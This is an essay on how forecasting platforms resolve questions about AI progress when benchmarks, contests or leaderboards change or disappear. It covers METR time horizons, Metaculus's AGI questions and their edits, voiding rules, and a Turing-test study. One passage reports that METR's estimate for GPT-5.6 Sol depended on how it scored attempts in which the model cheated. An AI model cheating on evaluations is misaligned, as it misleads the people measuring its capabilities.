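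The method needs tasks that the AI model fails. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds on nearly all of them, the curve reaches 50% at a length where there are few or no tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. A few results, or a different assumption about the curve's shape, can then change the estimate substantially. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR researcher explains that most other reasonable changes to the statistical model would lower the recent 50% horizons further.

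METR now warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026 it estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

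"At least 16 hours" is a poor fit for a question that requires a single number. Resolving it as exactly 16 would favour a forecaster who expected 16 hours over one who expected 40, although METR has given no reason to prefer either forecast. Voiding the question would treat both forecasters the same as one who was wrongly confident of five hours.

A better method is to score forecasters on what METR did establish. The log score for a numerical question normally uses the probability density that a forecaster gave to the exact answer. If METR gives only a lower limit, the platform can use the total probability that the forecaster put on every answer from that limit upwards:

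score = ln P(horizon ≥ 16 hours)

A forecaster who put 70% of their probability above 16 hours scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36, and one who put 20% there scores ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The rule doesn't distinguish between a forecaster who expected 20 hours and one who expected 200, because nobody yet knows which was closer. Metaculus can already resolve a question as above the top of its range, so a question whose range ends at 16 hours would produce this result without a special rule.

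METR's confidence interval for Mythos starts well below 16 hours, so the model's true horizon might be shorter than that. This would matter for a question about the true horizon, but most of these questions are about the figure METR reports, so the 16-hour lower limit still applies to them.

Questions with ranges or thresholds are easier to settle. The top option in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* is 16 hours or more, which matches METR's wording. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a series of thresholds that resolve separately. METR's Mythos result of at least 16 hours clearly settles "more than 14 hours" as YES. "More than 16 hours" is technically still undecided, because the time horizon could be exactly 16 hours, and all higher thresholds are undecided too. If METR has no longer tasks by the end of the year, the creator should not resolve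 those thresholds as NO, because that would treat a limit of METR's tasks as a limit of AI.

The GPT-5.6 Sol estimates are harder to handle because the question's creator would have to decide whether cheating counts. At 11.3 hours, the model passes the 10-hour threshold but not the 12-hour one. At 71 hours, it passes every threshold on the list, the highest of which is 50 hours.

Another Manifold market is about the ratio between Mythos's 50% and 80% horizons, and it requires an exact value for both. If the 80% horizon were three hours, the ratio would be known only to be at least 5.3, which might leave several of the market's options open.

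Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by predicting the 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon and so stays within the range of METR's tasks for longer. Manifold's *\[ACX 2026\] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* uses the 80% horizon and copies its resolution from Metaculus. Traders put the probability at 86%, but one of them expected the market to resolve N/A, arguing that the 50% measure was about to collapse and METR might not bother to continue.

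### Publishers that close

Papers with Code was a website that collected research results and showed the best score on each benchmark. It had about 1,500 leaderboards when Meta, its owner, shut it down in July 2025. The data remain public, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. But the live tables and the interface that let other programs query them are gone, as the rival service CodeSOTA records in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*.

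A question about the top score on a date before Papers with Code closed can still be resolved from its archive. A later date is a problem because nobody is adding results to the old tables. Someone from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has been building a successor, which he described under the name nielz_r in *Reviving Papers with Code*. AI agents extract the scores from papers and he checks them, but when he wrote the description he had covered only prominent papers he already knew held records. A platform that used the new site would have to decide whether it counted as the same source and whether a missing paper might contain a higher score.

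Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. The leaderboard had ranked openly available models on several benchmarks, using the same procedure for each. Anyone with the models and the test problems can repeat the measurements, but a question about which model is "top of the leaderboard" cannot be resolved without the leaderboard. It is unclear whether any forecasting question depended on the leaderboard after it closed.

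One voided question in the AI Digest survey concerned a safety rating. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, rated the company's models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high during 2025. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Epoch AI reports that this question resolved as N/A and the questions about the other three areas resolved as Yes.

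The survey's organisers could have resolved the question as No. In its version, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report a rating of high or above by 31 December, and OpenAI could not report a rating it had abolished. But as with the cancelled Winograd contest, a No would have rewarded forecasters for something other than AI progress, in this case OpenAI's edit to a policy document.

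## How Metaculus's AGI questions have been worded and changed

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and each combines four tests. A single system has to pass all four, so losing one test can make the question impossible to resolve. Question 3479, usually called the weak AGI question, opened on 18 January 2020. Question 5121, the general AI question, opened on 23 August 2020 and has harder tests. Neither had resolved by late July 2026.

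### The weak AGI question

Anthony, who wrote the weak AGI question, chose tasks that "a typical college-educated human" could easily complete. One task is a Loebner-style Turing test, which someone would now have to stage specially. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued in May 2023 that the test was the hardest of the question's four parts because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

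Metaculus's administrators also noted that Loebner judges had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that the Turing-test part requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. A program that fooled casual visitors to a website would therefore not qualify. This interpretation makes the part stricter without changing the wording of the criteria, so anyone who reads only the criteria will miss it.

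The language part requires a 90% score on Winograd-style problems, which are still available and largely saturated. The criteria require "a robust version" of the challenge but don't define "robust". The word presumably excludes a problem set so small and widely published that a system could have memorized the answers.

The mathematics part uses the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Given only images of the pages, a system has to reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an exam from between about 2015 and 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The SAT is now shorter and taken on a computer, but this matters little because the old papers still exist and the comparison is with students of the time. This part is well within the reach of current systems.

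The last part is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little indication of whether it is doing well. The system must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play (21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second), using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. Play time is added up across copies, so ten copies playing in parallel would reach the limit in ten hours.

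The game still runs on emulators, so this test can't disappear as the Loebner Prize did, but an AI company gains little by running it. The criteria also leave open whether a system may have read a walkthrough during training. They limit hours of play, but a language model might know the layout of the rooms before it starts playing.

A further condition is that the system be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. According to Metaculus, this is to exclude a program "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" for the individual tests. The condition has a simple consequence for the timing. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which any system first passes each part, and *T* is the date on which one system first satisfies all four, then:

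*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

The two sides can be far apart if the first system to master the game can't hold a conversation.

Metaculus will resolve the question to the first date on which the system and its capabilities were publicly described, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. If a company describes a system in 2027 and a dispute about its Turing test delays that judgement until 2029, the answer is still 2027.

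### The general AI question

The tasks in the general AI question need only be possible for "at least some humans". Its two-hour Turing test doesn't depend on a contest. The judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and try to expose the computer. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

The robotics part requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, using any suitable robotic hardware. There is no regular contest or leaderboard for this. Because of the words "or the equivalent of", the question can still be resolved if the kit goes out of production, but someone would have to decide which other models are as difficult.

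The knowledge part uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020. This part now requires an average of at least 90%. The questions are still public, and the benchmark is saturated, with leading models averaging above 90%.

The programming part uses APPS, a collection of coding problems from another group that Hendrycks led. A system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems, and only its first answer to each counts. Under this rule, a system with a 40% chance of solving any given problem would score 40%. If it could make five independent attempts at each problem and submit the best, it would score 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, which is enough to pass.

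APPS is still available to run, though AI companies now mostly report other coding benchmarks.

### What Metaculus changed

No single document shows how the two questions developed, but comparing copies on other websites, including Andy Matuschak's notes, shows at least four changes.

| Clause | Earlier version | Later version | Time of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of 3479 | First "Artificial General Intelligence system" | First "weakly general AI system" | By March 2023 |
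| SAT part of 3479 | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | No limit | Between March 2023 and March 2026 |
| MMLU part of 5121 | At least 75% in every subject and a 90% average | A 90% average | By 26 February 2026 |
| Link to the car's assembly guide in 5121 | Presumably the publisher's own page | An archived copy from 9 January 2025 | Between 9 January 2025 and 26 February 2026 |

It is unclear who made any of these changes, and Metaculus doesn't appear to have published its reasons. The probable reasons are easier to work out for some changes than for others.

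The original title of the weak AGI question suggested a much more capable system than the criteria required. The introduction described the definition as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in another Metaculus question about human-machine parity. Some readers still cited the forecast as a date for fully general AI, and forecasters complained that the title and the criteria didn't match. The new title appears in Our World in Data's copy of the question, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which is dated to the question's opening but shows the text as it stood by March 2023. Metaculus had probably changed the title earlier, since forecasters in a 2022 tournament were already referring to the "Weak AGI" question.

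The new title changed what a casual reader would take the forecast to mean, but the criteria for success stayed the same. The sentence that had defined "an artificial general intelligence" now defined an "AI system", with the same four tests.

Removing the limit on SAT papers in the training data was a substantive change to the criteria. The limit was meant to stop a system from doing well by memorizing past papers, and it allowed any amount of training on other mathematics problems. But SAT papers are so widely available online that a large language model has very likely seen more than ten of them, and its developer is unlikely to publish a complete list of the training data. Under the old wording, a model that was excellent at mathematics could still fail this part, or at least it could be impossible to verify that it had passed.

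The removal is defensible because systems now solve many of the far harder problems in FrontierMath, most of which are unpublished, so memorization is no longer needed to explain a good SAT score. Still, people who forecast a late date because they expected the training-data rule to cause trouble were right about the old question and may lose points on the new one.

The MMLU change is harder to assess. Manifold's copy of the general AI question still has the 75% minimum in each subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserve the page as it was on 26 February and 15 March 2026, have only the 90% average. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 34% in the remaining one, not much better than the 25% it would get by guessing among four answers, would average exactly 90%. It would pass under the new wording but fail under the old.

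A minimum score for each subject fits the stated aim of competence in diverse fields better than an average does, but it is more vulnerable to chance and to mistakes in the test. The smallest subjects have about 100 questions each, and a system that can answer 80% of such questions would score below 75% on about 9% of 100-question sets. If more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that answered everything correctly would miss the minimum. Metaculus may have wanted to avoid that problem, or may just have wanted a number that companies report.

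Both changes make the tests easier to pass. Every system that satisfies the old wording also satisfies the new one, so the edits can make the resolution date earlier but not later. The date could even fall before the edit, because it depends on when the qualifying system was first described.

According to Metaculus, the general AI question opened in August 2020, but the MMLU paper came out in September 2020 and the APPS paper in May 2021, and the car in the robotics part is a "circa-2021" model. Unless the recorded opening date is wrong, the question must have had at least one earlier revision, and the first forecasters were answering a version with at least some different tests. The version on Manifold is older than the current one, but it is not the original either.

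In March 2026, six and a half years after the last Loebner Prize contest, Metaculus's weak AGI question still required a Turing test of the type that would win the contest's silver medal. By then, someone had repaired the link to the instructions for a model car.

Leaving the Loebner wording alone is defensible, because any replacement would have forced Metaculus to choose a length, a number of judges and a pass mark after about 1,700 people had already forecast on the question. But Metaculus did change the SAT and MMLU parts while people were forecasting on them. Without an edit, whoever decides whether a system has passed will have to make the same choices.

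### Ethan Mollick's claim that only the Atari game remained

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on X that AI had met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, which left only the Atari game. He repeated the list on 10 March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

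These are three different systems, but the question requires a "unified" one. GPT-3 worked only with text, so it couldn't have read an SAT paper from images. For a list like Mollick's, the formula above gives the earliest date on which the question could have resolved, and the "unified" condition can make the real date later.

This objection is probably easy to overcome. Newer models are generally better than GPT-3 at understanding pronouns and better than GPT-4 at mathematics, so a single recent model could very likely pass both the Winograd and SAT parts. But no system on the list has documented results on every test.

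Whether the SAT claim holds depends on the version of the question. Blockchain.News describes the requirement as "75%", but the criteria refer to the 75th percentile, which compares a score with other students' scores and is not a share of correct answers. The difference doesn't matter here, because the same article puts GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile. The ten-exam limit would have been a bigger problem, because the March 2023 wording would have required OpenAI to show that GPT-4's training data contained fewer than ten SAT papers. That condition was gone by March 2026, and Mollick's claim looks much stronger under the later wording.

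The Turing-test claim is the most open to dispute because someone must decide how closely a newer experiment resembles the Loebner format. Blockchain.News cautions that the claims in these posts were not peer-reviewed validations.

"Only Atari" may also make the remaining part sound more trivial than it is. Some forecasters consider *Montezuma's Revenge* essential, because without it the question would be far from anything they would call AGI. It is the only one of the four tests that requires the system to learn a new task from limited experience. A model can pass the SAT and Winograd parts with what it learned in training. But failing to master one old video game is weak evidence that a system can't do useful work, and the absence of a result may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

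### New questions with their own tests

Question writers can leave an old question unchanged and write a new one that describes its test directly. On 19 July 2022 Metaculus opened question 11861, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* This format addresses weaknesses of many earlier Turing tests, in which conversations lasted a few minutes and judges knew little about chatbots. The question was still open in October 2025 and had 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as the weak AGI question had, which is one drawback of starting again.

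The Forecasting Research Institute combined parts of both Metaculus questions for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and 89 experts made predictions over four months. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists four requirements for "advanced AI". The two-hour adversarial Turing test, the questions across many fields and the APPS problems resemble parts of the general AI question. The fourth, a 100-hour limit on learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, comes from the weak AGI question. The institute left out the Loebner Prize, the Winograd schemas, the SAT and the model car.

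The tournament's superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and its experts had 2046. When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. Who was forecasting evidently mattered a great deal, and the wording does not explain these gaps. The superforecasters and the experts disagreed by 14 years about identical criteria. The tournament's question also had no robotics part, which should have made it easier in that respect than Metaculus's general AI question, yet the superforecasters' median was 20 years later.

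In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, adapted a Metaculus question to define AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable human, in the top 5% of the population, who can consult experts. The judges must try in good faith to identify the AI, and the human participants must try to show that they are human. For the AI to pass, at least half the judges must rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

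That rule is much kinder to a perfect imitator than the usual account of the Loebner silver medal. Suppose there are three human participants and four judges, and the judges cannot tell the AI from a person. Each judge's ranking is then random, and the AI comes last in only a quarter of the rankings. It beats at least one human with each judge 75% of the time, so its chance of doing this with two or more of the four judges is:

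1 − 0.25⁴ − 4 × 0.75 × 0.25³ ≈ 95%

The equivalent chance of winning the silver medal was 69%. A written pass mark ends the argument about what "silver" meant and can also remove much of the luck.

Samotsvety also told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit", to avoid awkward edge cases. This suits a group that wants to publish its best estimate of when AGI will arrive, but it would suit a scored question less well, because two people could agree on everything a system had done and still disagree about whether it met the spirit of the definition.

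Metaculus also has separate questions about some of the individual tests. *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) is about MMLU and was still taking forecasts in November 2025. Leading models were by then averaging above 90% on MMLU, so its criteria may well be stricter than the current MMLU part of the general AI question. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, compared with 100 hours in the weak AGI question, so a system could satisfy the Atari part of the weak AGI question without resolving this one. Metaculus can still score forecasts on separate questions like these if it voids the combined question.

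### Questions that depend on the originals

Other forecasts start from the AGI questions or copy their wording, so editing a question can affect people who have never looked at it.

In May 2020, Metaculus opened question 4264, on the number of years between the silver Turing test and AGI. It stops taking forecasts on 1 January 2030. When it opened, the weak AGI question was three and a half months old and the general AI question did not yet exist. An administrator resolving question 4264 today could reasonably take the AGI date from either one. At one point in 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weak AGI question and July 2032 for the general AI question, nearly five years apart, while the median for question 4264 was 1.3 years.

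Voiding the weak AGI question would not automatically void question 4264, because an administrator could still use the date from the general AI question. But the administrator would also need a date for the silver test. If Metaculus replaced that test with an easier one, the question's interval would begin earlier and probably be longer, even if AGI arrived when forecasters expected.

The same problem affects questions about what happens after weak AGI. The page for Anthony's question links to two of these, one about the number of months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI (median 42.2) and one about the number of months to a superintelligent "oracle" (median 19.7). If an edit to the weak AGI criteria moved the date of weak AGI two years earlier, the first interval would grow by 24 months, more than half its median, even though superintelligence would arrive on the same date. If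 Metaculus voided the weak AGI question, neither interval would have an official starting point.

The creator of Manifold's copy of the general AI question wrote that it "resolves according to the same criteria" as the Metaculus question, then pasted in the version of the criteria that required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. If a system passes everything else but scores 34% in one subject, Metaculus could resolve its question even though the system would fail the criteria copied to Manifold. The creator would then have to choose between the copied criteria and Metaculus's current ones.

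The outdated Manifold copy would have an advantage if Metaculus ever voided the original, because the market has its own full set of criteria, which its creator could keep applying. Traders would need to know in advance whether the creator intended to do that, because the phrase "mirror of the Metaculus question" could also suggest that the market should be voided.

A market without its own criteria is more exposed to changes in the question it depends on. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves only after the general AI question does. It resolves NO if the market's creator is comfortable calling the successful system AGI, and traders gave YES a 76% chance. Relaxing the MMLU requirement should make YES slightly more likely, since a less capable system could now qualify. If Metaculus voided the general AI question, there would be no successful system to judge, and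 N/A would be the natural resolution.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied less on Metaculus. It cites the weak AGI question but resolves YES only if "industry experts" agree that the milestone was reached by the deadline, and NO otherwise, so its creator could settle it without waiting for a ruling from Metaculus. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that industry experts are biased. Another bet on NO because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, which made sense only if the experts would apply the Metaculus criteria and not their own idea of weak AGI.

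## Voiding the question when its terms can no longer be applied

When Metaculus voided its question about the Loebner silver medal, five people lost a forecast. Voiding the weak AGI question would leave about 1,700 people without a score, and some of them may have been forecasting since 2020. If nobody can apply the written terms any more, the argument for voiding it anyway is that any other outcome would be unfair to some of them.

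### The fairness argument

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract because forecasters use them to know what they are predicting and, by taking part, agree to be scored by them. Two careful readers can reasonably interpret the criteria differently. If Metaculus then adopts one interpretation, the forecaster who used the other probably gets a poor score through no fault of their own.

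Question 73, about the "silver" Turing test, could easily produce this result. Suppose two forecasters agree that chatbots will very likely be good enough to pass by 2026. One thinks "silver" means the Loebner Prize's own medal, knows that the contest has ended, and forecasts 5%. The other thinks any test in the same format counts, and forecasts 90%. If Metaculus resolves the question as Yes, their Baseline scores are −332 and +85. If it resolves as No, they are +93 and −232. Either way, their scores differ by more than 300 points because they interpreted "silver" differently.

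The forecast also becomes less useful. If some people answer 5% and others 90% because they are predicting different things, the median depends mostly on how many chose each reading. Someone who visits the page to learn about chatbots cannot separate the two groups.

Once a test has disappeared, anyone who chooses a new reading of the question can also see which forecasters would gain from it, so even an honest choice may look like favouritism. Voiding doesn't entirely remove this problem, since it spares anyone who was about to score −232, but it doesn't require an administrator to pick a winner.

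Metaculus is reluctant to void questions. It calls such endings "disappointing and unsatisfying" and follows the written text whenever it can. In its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025), which govern a contest with a $30,000 prize pool, Metaculus promises to avoid voiding "to the maximum extent possible". That promise is harder to keep for long-range questions because, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities points out, the world has more time to change in ways that leave a question without a clear answer.

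### Which label each failure would get

Metaculus reserves Ambiguous for questions where the facts are unclear, and Annulled for those where the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. It gives three main grounds for annulment: the criteria do not cover what happened, they rest on an assumption that proved false, or they are lopsided, with a clear route to Yes and none to No. A question about whether any company's unreleased model has ever passed a Turing test in private would be lopsided, because a company could confirm that it had happened but nobody could show that it hadn't.

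A question about a cancelled contest would normally be Annulled. Everybody agrees that there was no Winograd contest in 2018, so the facts are clear, but the question depended on the contest taking place. An administrator should first check whether the question can still be answered as written, as the one about "significant progress" arguably could. "What will the best score be?" can't be answered if no contest was held.

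A corrected dataset can also be a reason to resolve a question as Annulled, but only if a system passes on one version and fails on the other, and the criteria don't specify which counts. Suppose the question sets a threshold of 80% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. If a system passes that threshold on both the original and the corrected problems, Yes is a fair resolution.

A question that relies on a closed leaderboard could be Ambiguous or Annulled. If it is about the best score that any system has achieved, that score still exists without the leaderboard, but people may be unable to establish it, which makes the question Ambiguous. If it is about which model will be top on a date after the leaderboard closed, the question should be Annulled, because no model was top on that date. Metaculus would first look for a replacement source and would need a label only if that failed.

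The distinction is not always this clear. Metaculus says a question can be annulled if it assumed that an organisation would provide information and the organisation did not, but a publisher that stops publishing is also a source that is no longer available. Metaculus accepts that some of its examples fit more than one category. The overlap doesn't affect forecasters' scores, because questions with either label are not scored, but anyone studying why questions fail would need to count both.

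### Editing a question while people are forecasting

An administrator who notices a problem early can try to fix the wording. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call changes after a question opens "highly discouraged", because they can alter details that people have already based forecasts on. Metaculus typically records any change it makes in the question and in the comments.

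Metaculus considers it most appropriate to clarify a question when the question opened recently, its criteria conflict with each other, or the new wording adds detail without substantially changing the meaning. Otherwise, it often has to void the question.

The question's age matters because Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. A forecaster can update after an edit, but the earlier forecasts still count for the days they were in effect.

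Take a yes-or-no question that is open for 1,000 days. A forecaster gives 20% because the test is hard. Metaculus then makes the test easier, the forecaster moves to 80% the same day, and the question resolves as Yes. If the edit came on day 10, the average Baseline score is:

0.01 × (−132) + 0.99 × 68 ≈ +66

If it came on day 900, the score is:

0.9 × (−132) + 0.1 × 68 ≈ −112

The forecaster reacted perfectly in both cases. A steady 20% forecast would have earned +68 under the old wording if the original test had produced a No. A forecaster who had stopped visiting the site would do worse still, because they wouldn't update.

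The changes to the weak AGI question are hard to reconcile with these rules. Metaculus removed the limit on SAT papers in the training data at least three years after the question opened. This made the test easier instead of adding detail, and the old limit didn't conflict with the other criteria. Metaculus has some discretion, because its rules only describe when edits are "typically" appropriate, but this looks like the kind of late change the fairness argument is meant to prevent.

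Forecasters have a reason to report a missing test promptly. If nobody raised the problem while the question was open, Metaculus requires stronger evidence from people who complain after it closes.

### Manifold's argument against N/A

Manifold used to let market creators void their markets by resolving them "N/A". Now only moderators and staff can do this, and Manifold tells creators not to set up markets expecting that option to be available.

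An N/A resolution on Manifold reverses every trade. Suppose a trader buys YES shares for 30 mana, sells them for 70, and loses the profit on another market. If moderators void the first market, Manifold takes back the 40 mana profit, and the trader's balance can fall below zero. People who still hold shares get back what they paid, and the creator recovers the cost of setting up the market.

Manifold also handles edits differently. In its *Guidance for running a market*, it expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable. A creator whose market relied on the Loebner Prize would therefore be expected to explain what counts now. A clarification can hurt traders as much as a late edit hurts forecasters on Metaculus. If it cuts the price from 60 to 20, everyone holding YES takes the loss at once.

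A Manifold guide for moderators allows three moderators to resolve an unclear market if its creator can't be persuaded to do so and all three agree that the evidence clearly favours one interpretation. Moderators resolve the market as N/A only if those options fail. The guide recommends waiting a couple of months for a creator to reply if the alternative is N/A.

The essay *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* gives several reasons to be reluctant to void a market. Voiding discards the work of traders who improved the price, and people have less reason to do that work if they expect the market to be voided. A market's creator can also use voiding to cheat. In the essay's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. The creator wins if aliens arrive. Otherwise, the creator argues about whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials,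 then proposes N/A as the fair compromise and gets the money back.

A commenter described a version of this that doesn't need a dishonest creator. A trader notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, buys the cheaper side, planning to demand N/A if the ruling goes against them. If a share that pays 100 mana costs 20, the trader either gains 80 or gets the 20 back. The essay's rule of thumb is that N/A may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whatever the outcome of the underlying event.

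Other traders defended N/A for questions that have become moot. One example was a market on whether the racehorse Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby, from which he was withdrawn on the morning of the race. A commenter argued for N/A because people betting on a horse race usually want to know which horse is fastest and aren't trying to predict a withdrawal. Another thought the answer was clearly No, since Forte had not won.

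The Loebner Prize raises the same disagreement. Someone forecasting the date of the first silver medal may have been thinking only about chatbots, and voiding the question protects them from a result that depended on sponsors. But the commenter who wanted N/A for Forte made an exception for markets created far in advance, where running in the race is part of the prediction. That exception fits AI questions rather well. The silver medal question's range extended to 2100, and a forecaster looking that far ahead should have considered whether the contest would survive.

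### Settling at the last price

If nobody can determine the outcome when a contract expires, Kalshi, where people trade with dollars, may pay each side according to the last traded price instead of refunding traders. A contract that last traded at 10 cents for Yes and 90 cents for No would pay those amounts. If there is no last price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, a committee decides how to divide the money. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that traders have no independent appeal.

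Kalshi has applied the same approach to some contracts on competitions. Under one set of its terms, if organisers cancel an entire competition before any part of the outcome can be known, contracts settle at the last fair price.

This affects traders differently from an N/A on Manifold. A person who buys at 30 cents and still holds the contract when it settles at 70 makes 40 cents, whereas a Manifold trader would only recover the stake. A person who bought at 90 loses 20 cents. Early traders keep the reward for moving the price in what later traders saw as the right direction, and nobody has to return money from an earlier sale.

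Settling at the last traded price doesn't determine what happened. If Kalshi had listed the cancelled Winograd contest and Yes had last traded at 33 cents, Yes would pay 33 cents and No would pay 67. A trader who had bought No at 67 cents, expecting the cancellation, would break even. The price would also be a poor guide to the outcome if traders had already heard that the contest was in trouble and were guessing how Kalshi would apply its rules.

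Kalshi has continued to change those rules. In March 2026 it proposed stating explicitly that a contract whose main subject dies would settle at the last price before the death, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The proposal followed complaints about how Kalshi handled such a case in a contract with about $21.7 million in trading volume.

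### Discarding a forecast whose answer seems known

The main objection to voiding a question is that people sometimes know what happened to the capability they cared about. Metaculus forecasters received nothing for their prediction of 88.7% for the Winograd contest, although language models had reached about that level on published schemas.

A defender of voiding can reply that forecasters had predicted the result of a contest, not the results in published papers. A forecaster might have expected 90% on published schemas and 70% in a contest, but could enter only the contest prediction. If Metaculus had resolved the question from published papers, this forecaster would have received a poor score for a view that may have been correct.

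Voiding the question also leaves the forecast on record, so anyone can compare the 88.7% with the published results and decide how much credit it deserves. But the forecast no longer gets a score, which is a real loss when there are so few long-range questions about AI.

The reply works well for the Winograd contest because careful readers could disagree about the result. It is weaker when every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Suppose informed judges hold a series of 25-minute Turing tests with a system and do no better than chance. People who disagree about whether the silver medal required two of four judges or three should still accept that the system has met the standard, so voiding the weak AGI question because the Loebner Prize no longer exists would protect nobody.

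They might still disagree about the date, with one reading giving 2026 and a stricter one 2028. But two years is a small difference on a question whose range of dates extends to 2200, and most forecasters would probably prefer a score based on either date to no score at all.

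## Replacing the lost test with an equivalent

If Metaculus administrators judge a question's source to be "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they try to replace it with a functional equivalent, which is another source that measures the same thing, before they consider voiding the question. The question's author can override this default, for example by writing that the question will resolve as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

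The three adjectives cover most of the failures described so far. The Loebner Prize is defunct, SWE-bench Verified is obsolete in OpenAI's view, and errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems made the original version inadequate for many purposes. The policy sets no standard for how similar a replacement must be, so administrators have to decide case by case.

### What an organisation will do and what is true

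Some questions are about what a particular organisation will do or announce. Metaculus gives the example of how many votes a presidential candidate will win according to the US Electoral College. No other count could replace the Electoral College's, because its votes are the outcome. Other questions are about a fact, and name an organisation only as a good source for it. Metaculus's example is the number of COVID-19 deaths in the US in 2021 according to the CDC, the national public health agency. If the CDC had stopped counting, another agency's estimate could have settled the question.

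A simple check is whether the question still makes sense without the organisation's name. No substitute is possible for the questions about the Loebner silver medal and OpenAI's persuasion rating, because they depend on a particular organisation's award or rating. Question 73, on the "silver" Turing test, and the weak AGI question require only a type of test, so an equivalent could be used.

Metaculus concedes that what a question's author intended is often unclear. The question about the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd contest was literally about one event, but most readers of the forecast probably wanted to know how well programs could work out what a pronoun refers to. On that reading, published scores could have replaced the contest.

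### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

The most obvious replacement for the Loebner finals is an experiment by Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* presented their first results in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed in May 2026 and added a longer test.

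In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one program, and then decided which was human. The conversations lasted up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages.

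Two of the programs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer version also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

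The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human. If they could not tell the difference, the figure would be 50%.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
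| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's poor results show that the interrogators were not simply guessing. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* pointed out that a chatbot gives itself away by knowing too much, and suggested that better instructions might be enough to fix this. That suggestion now looks right. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

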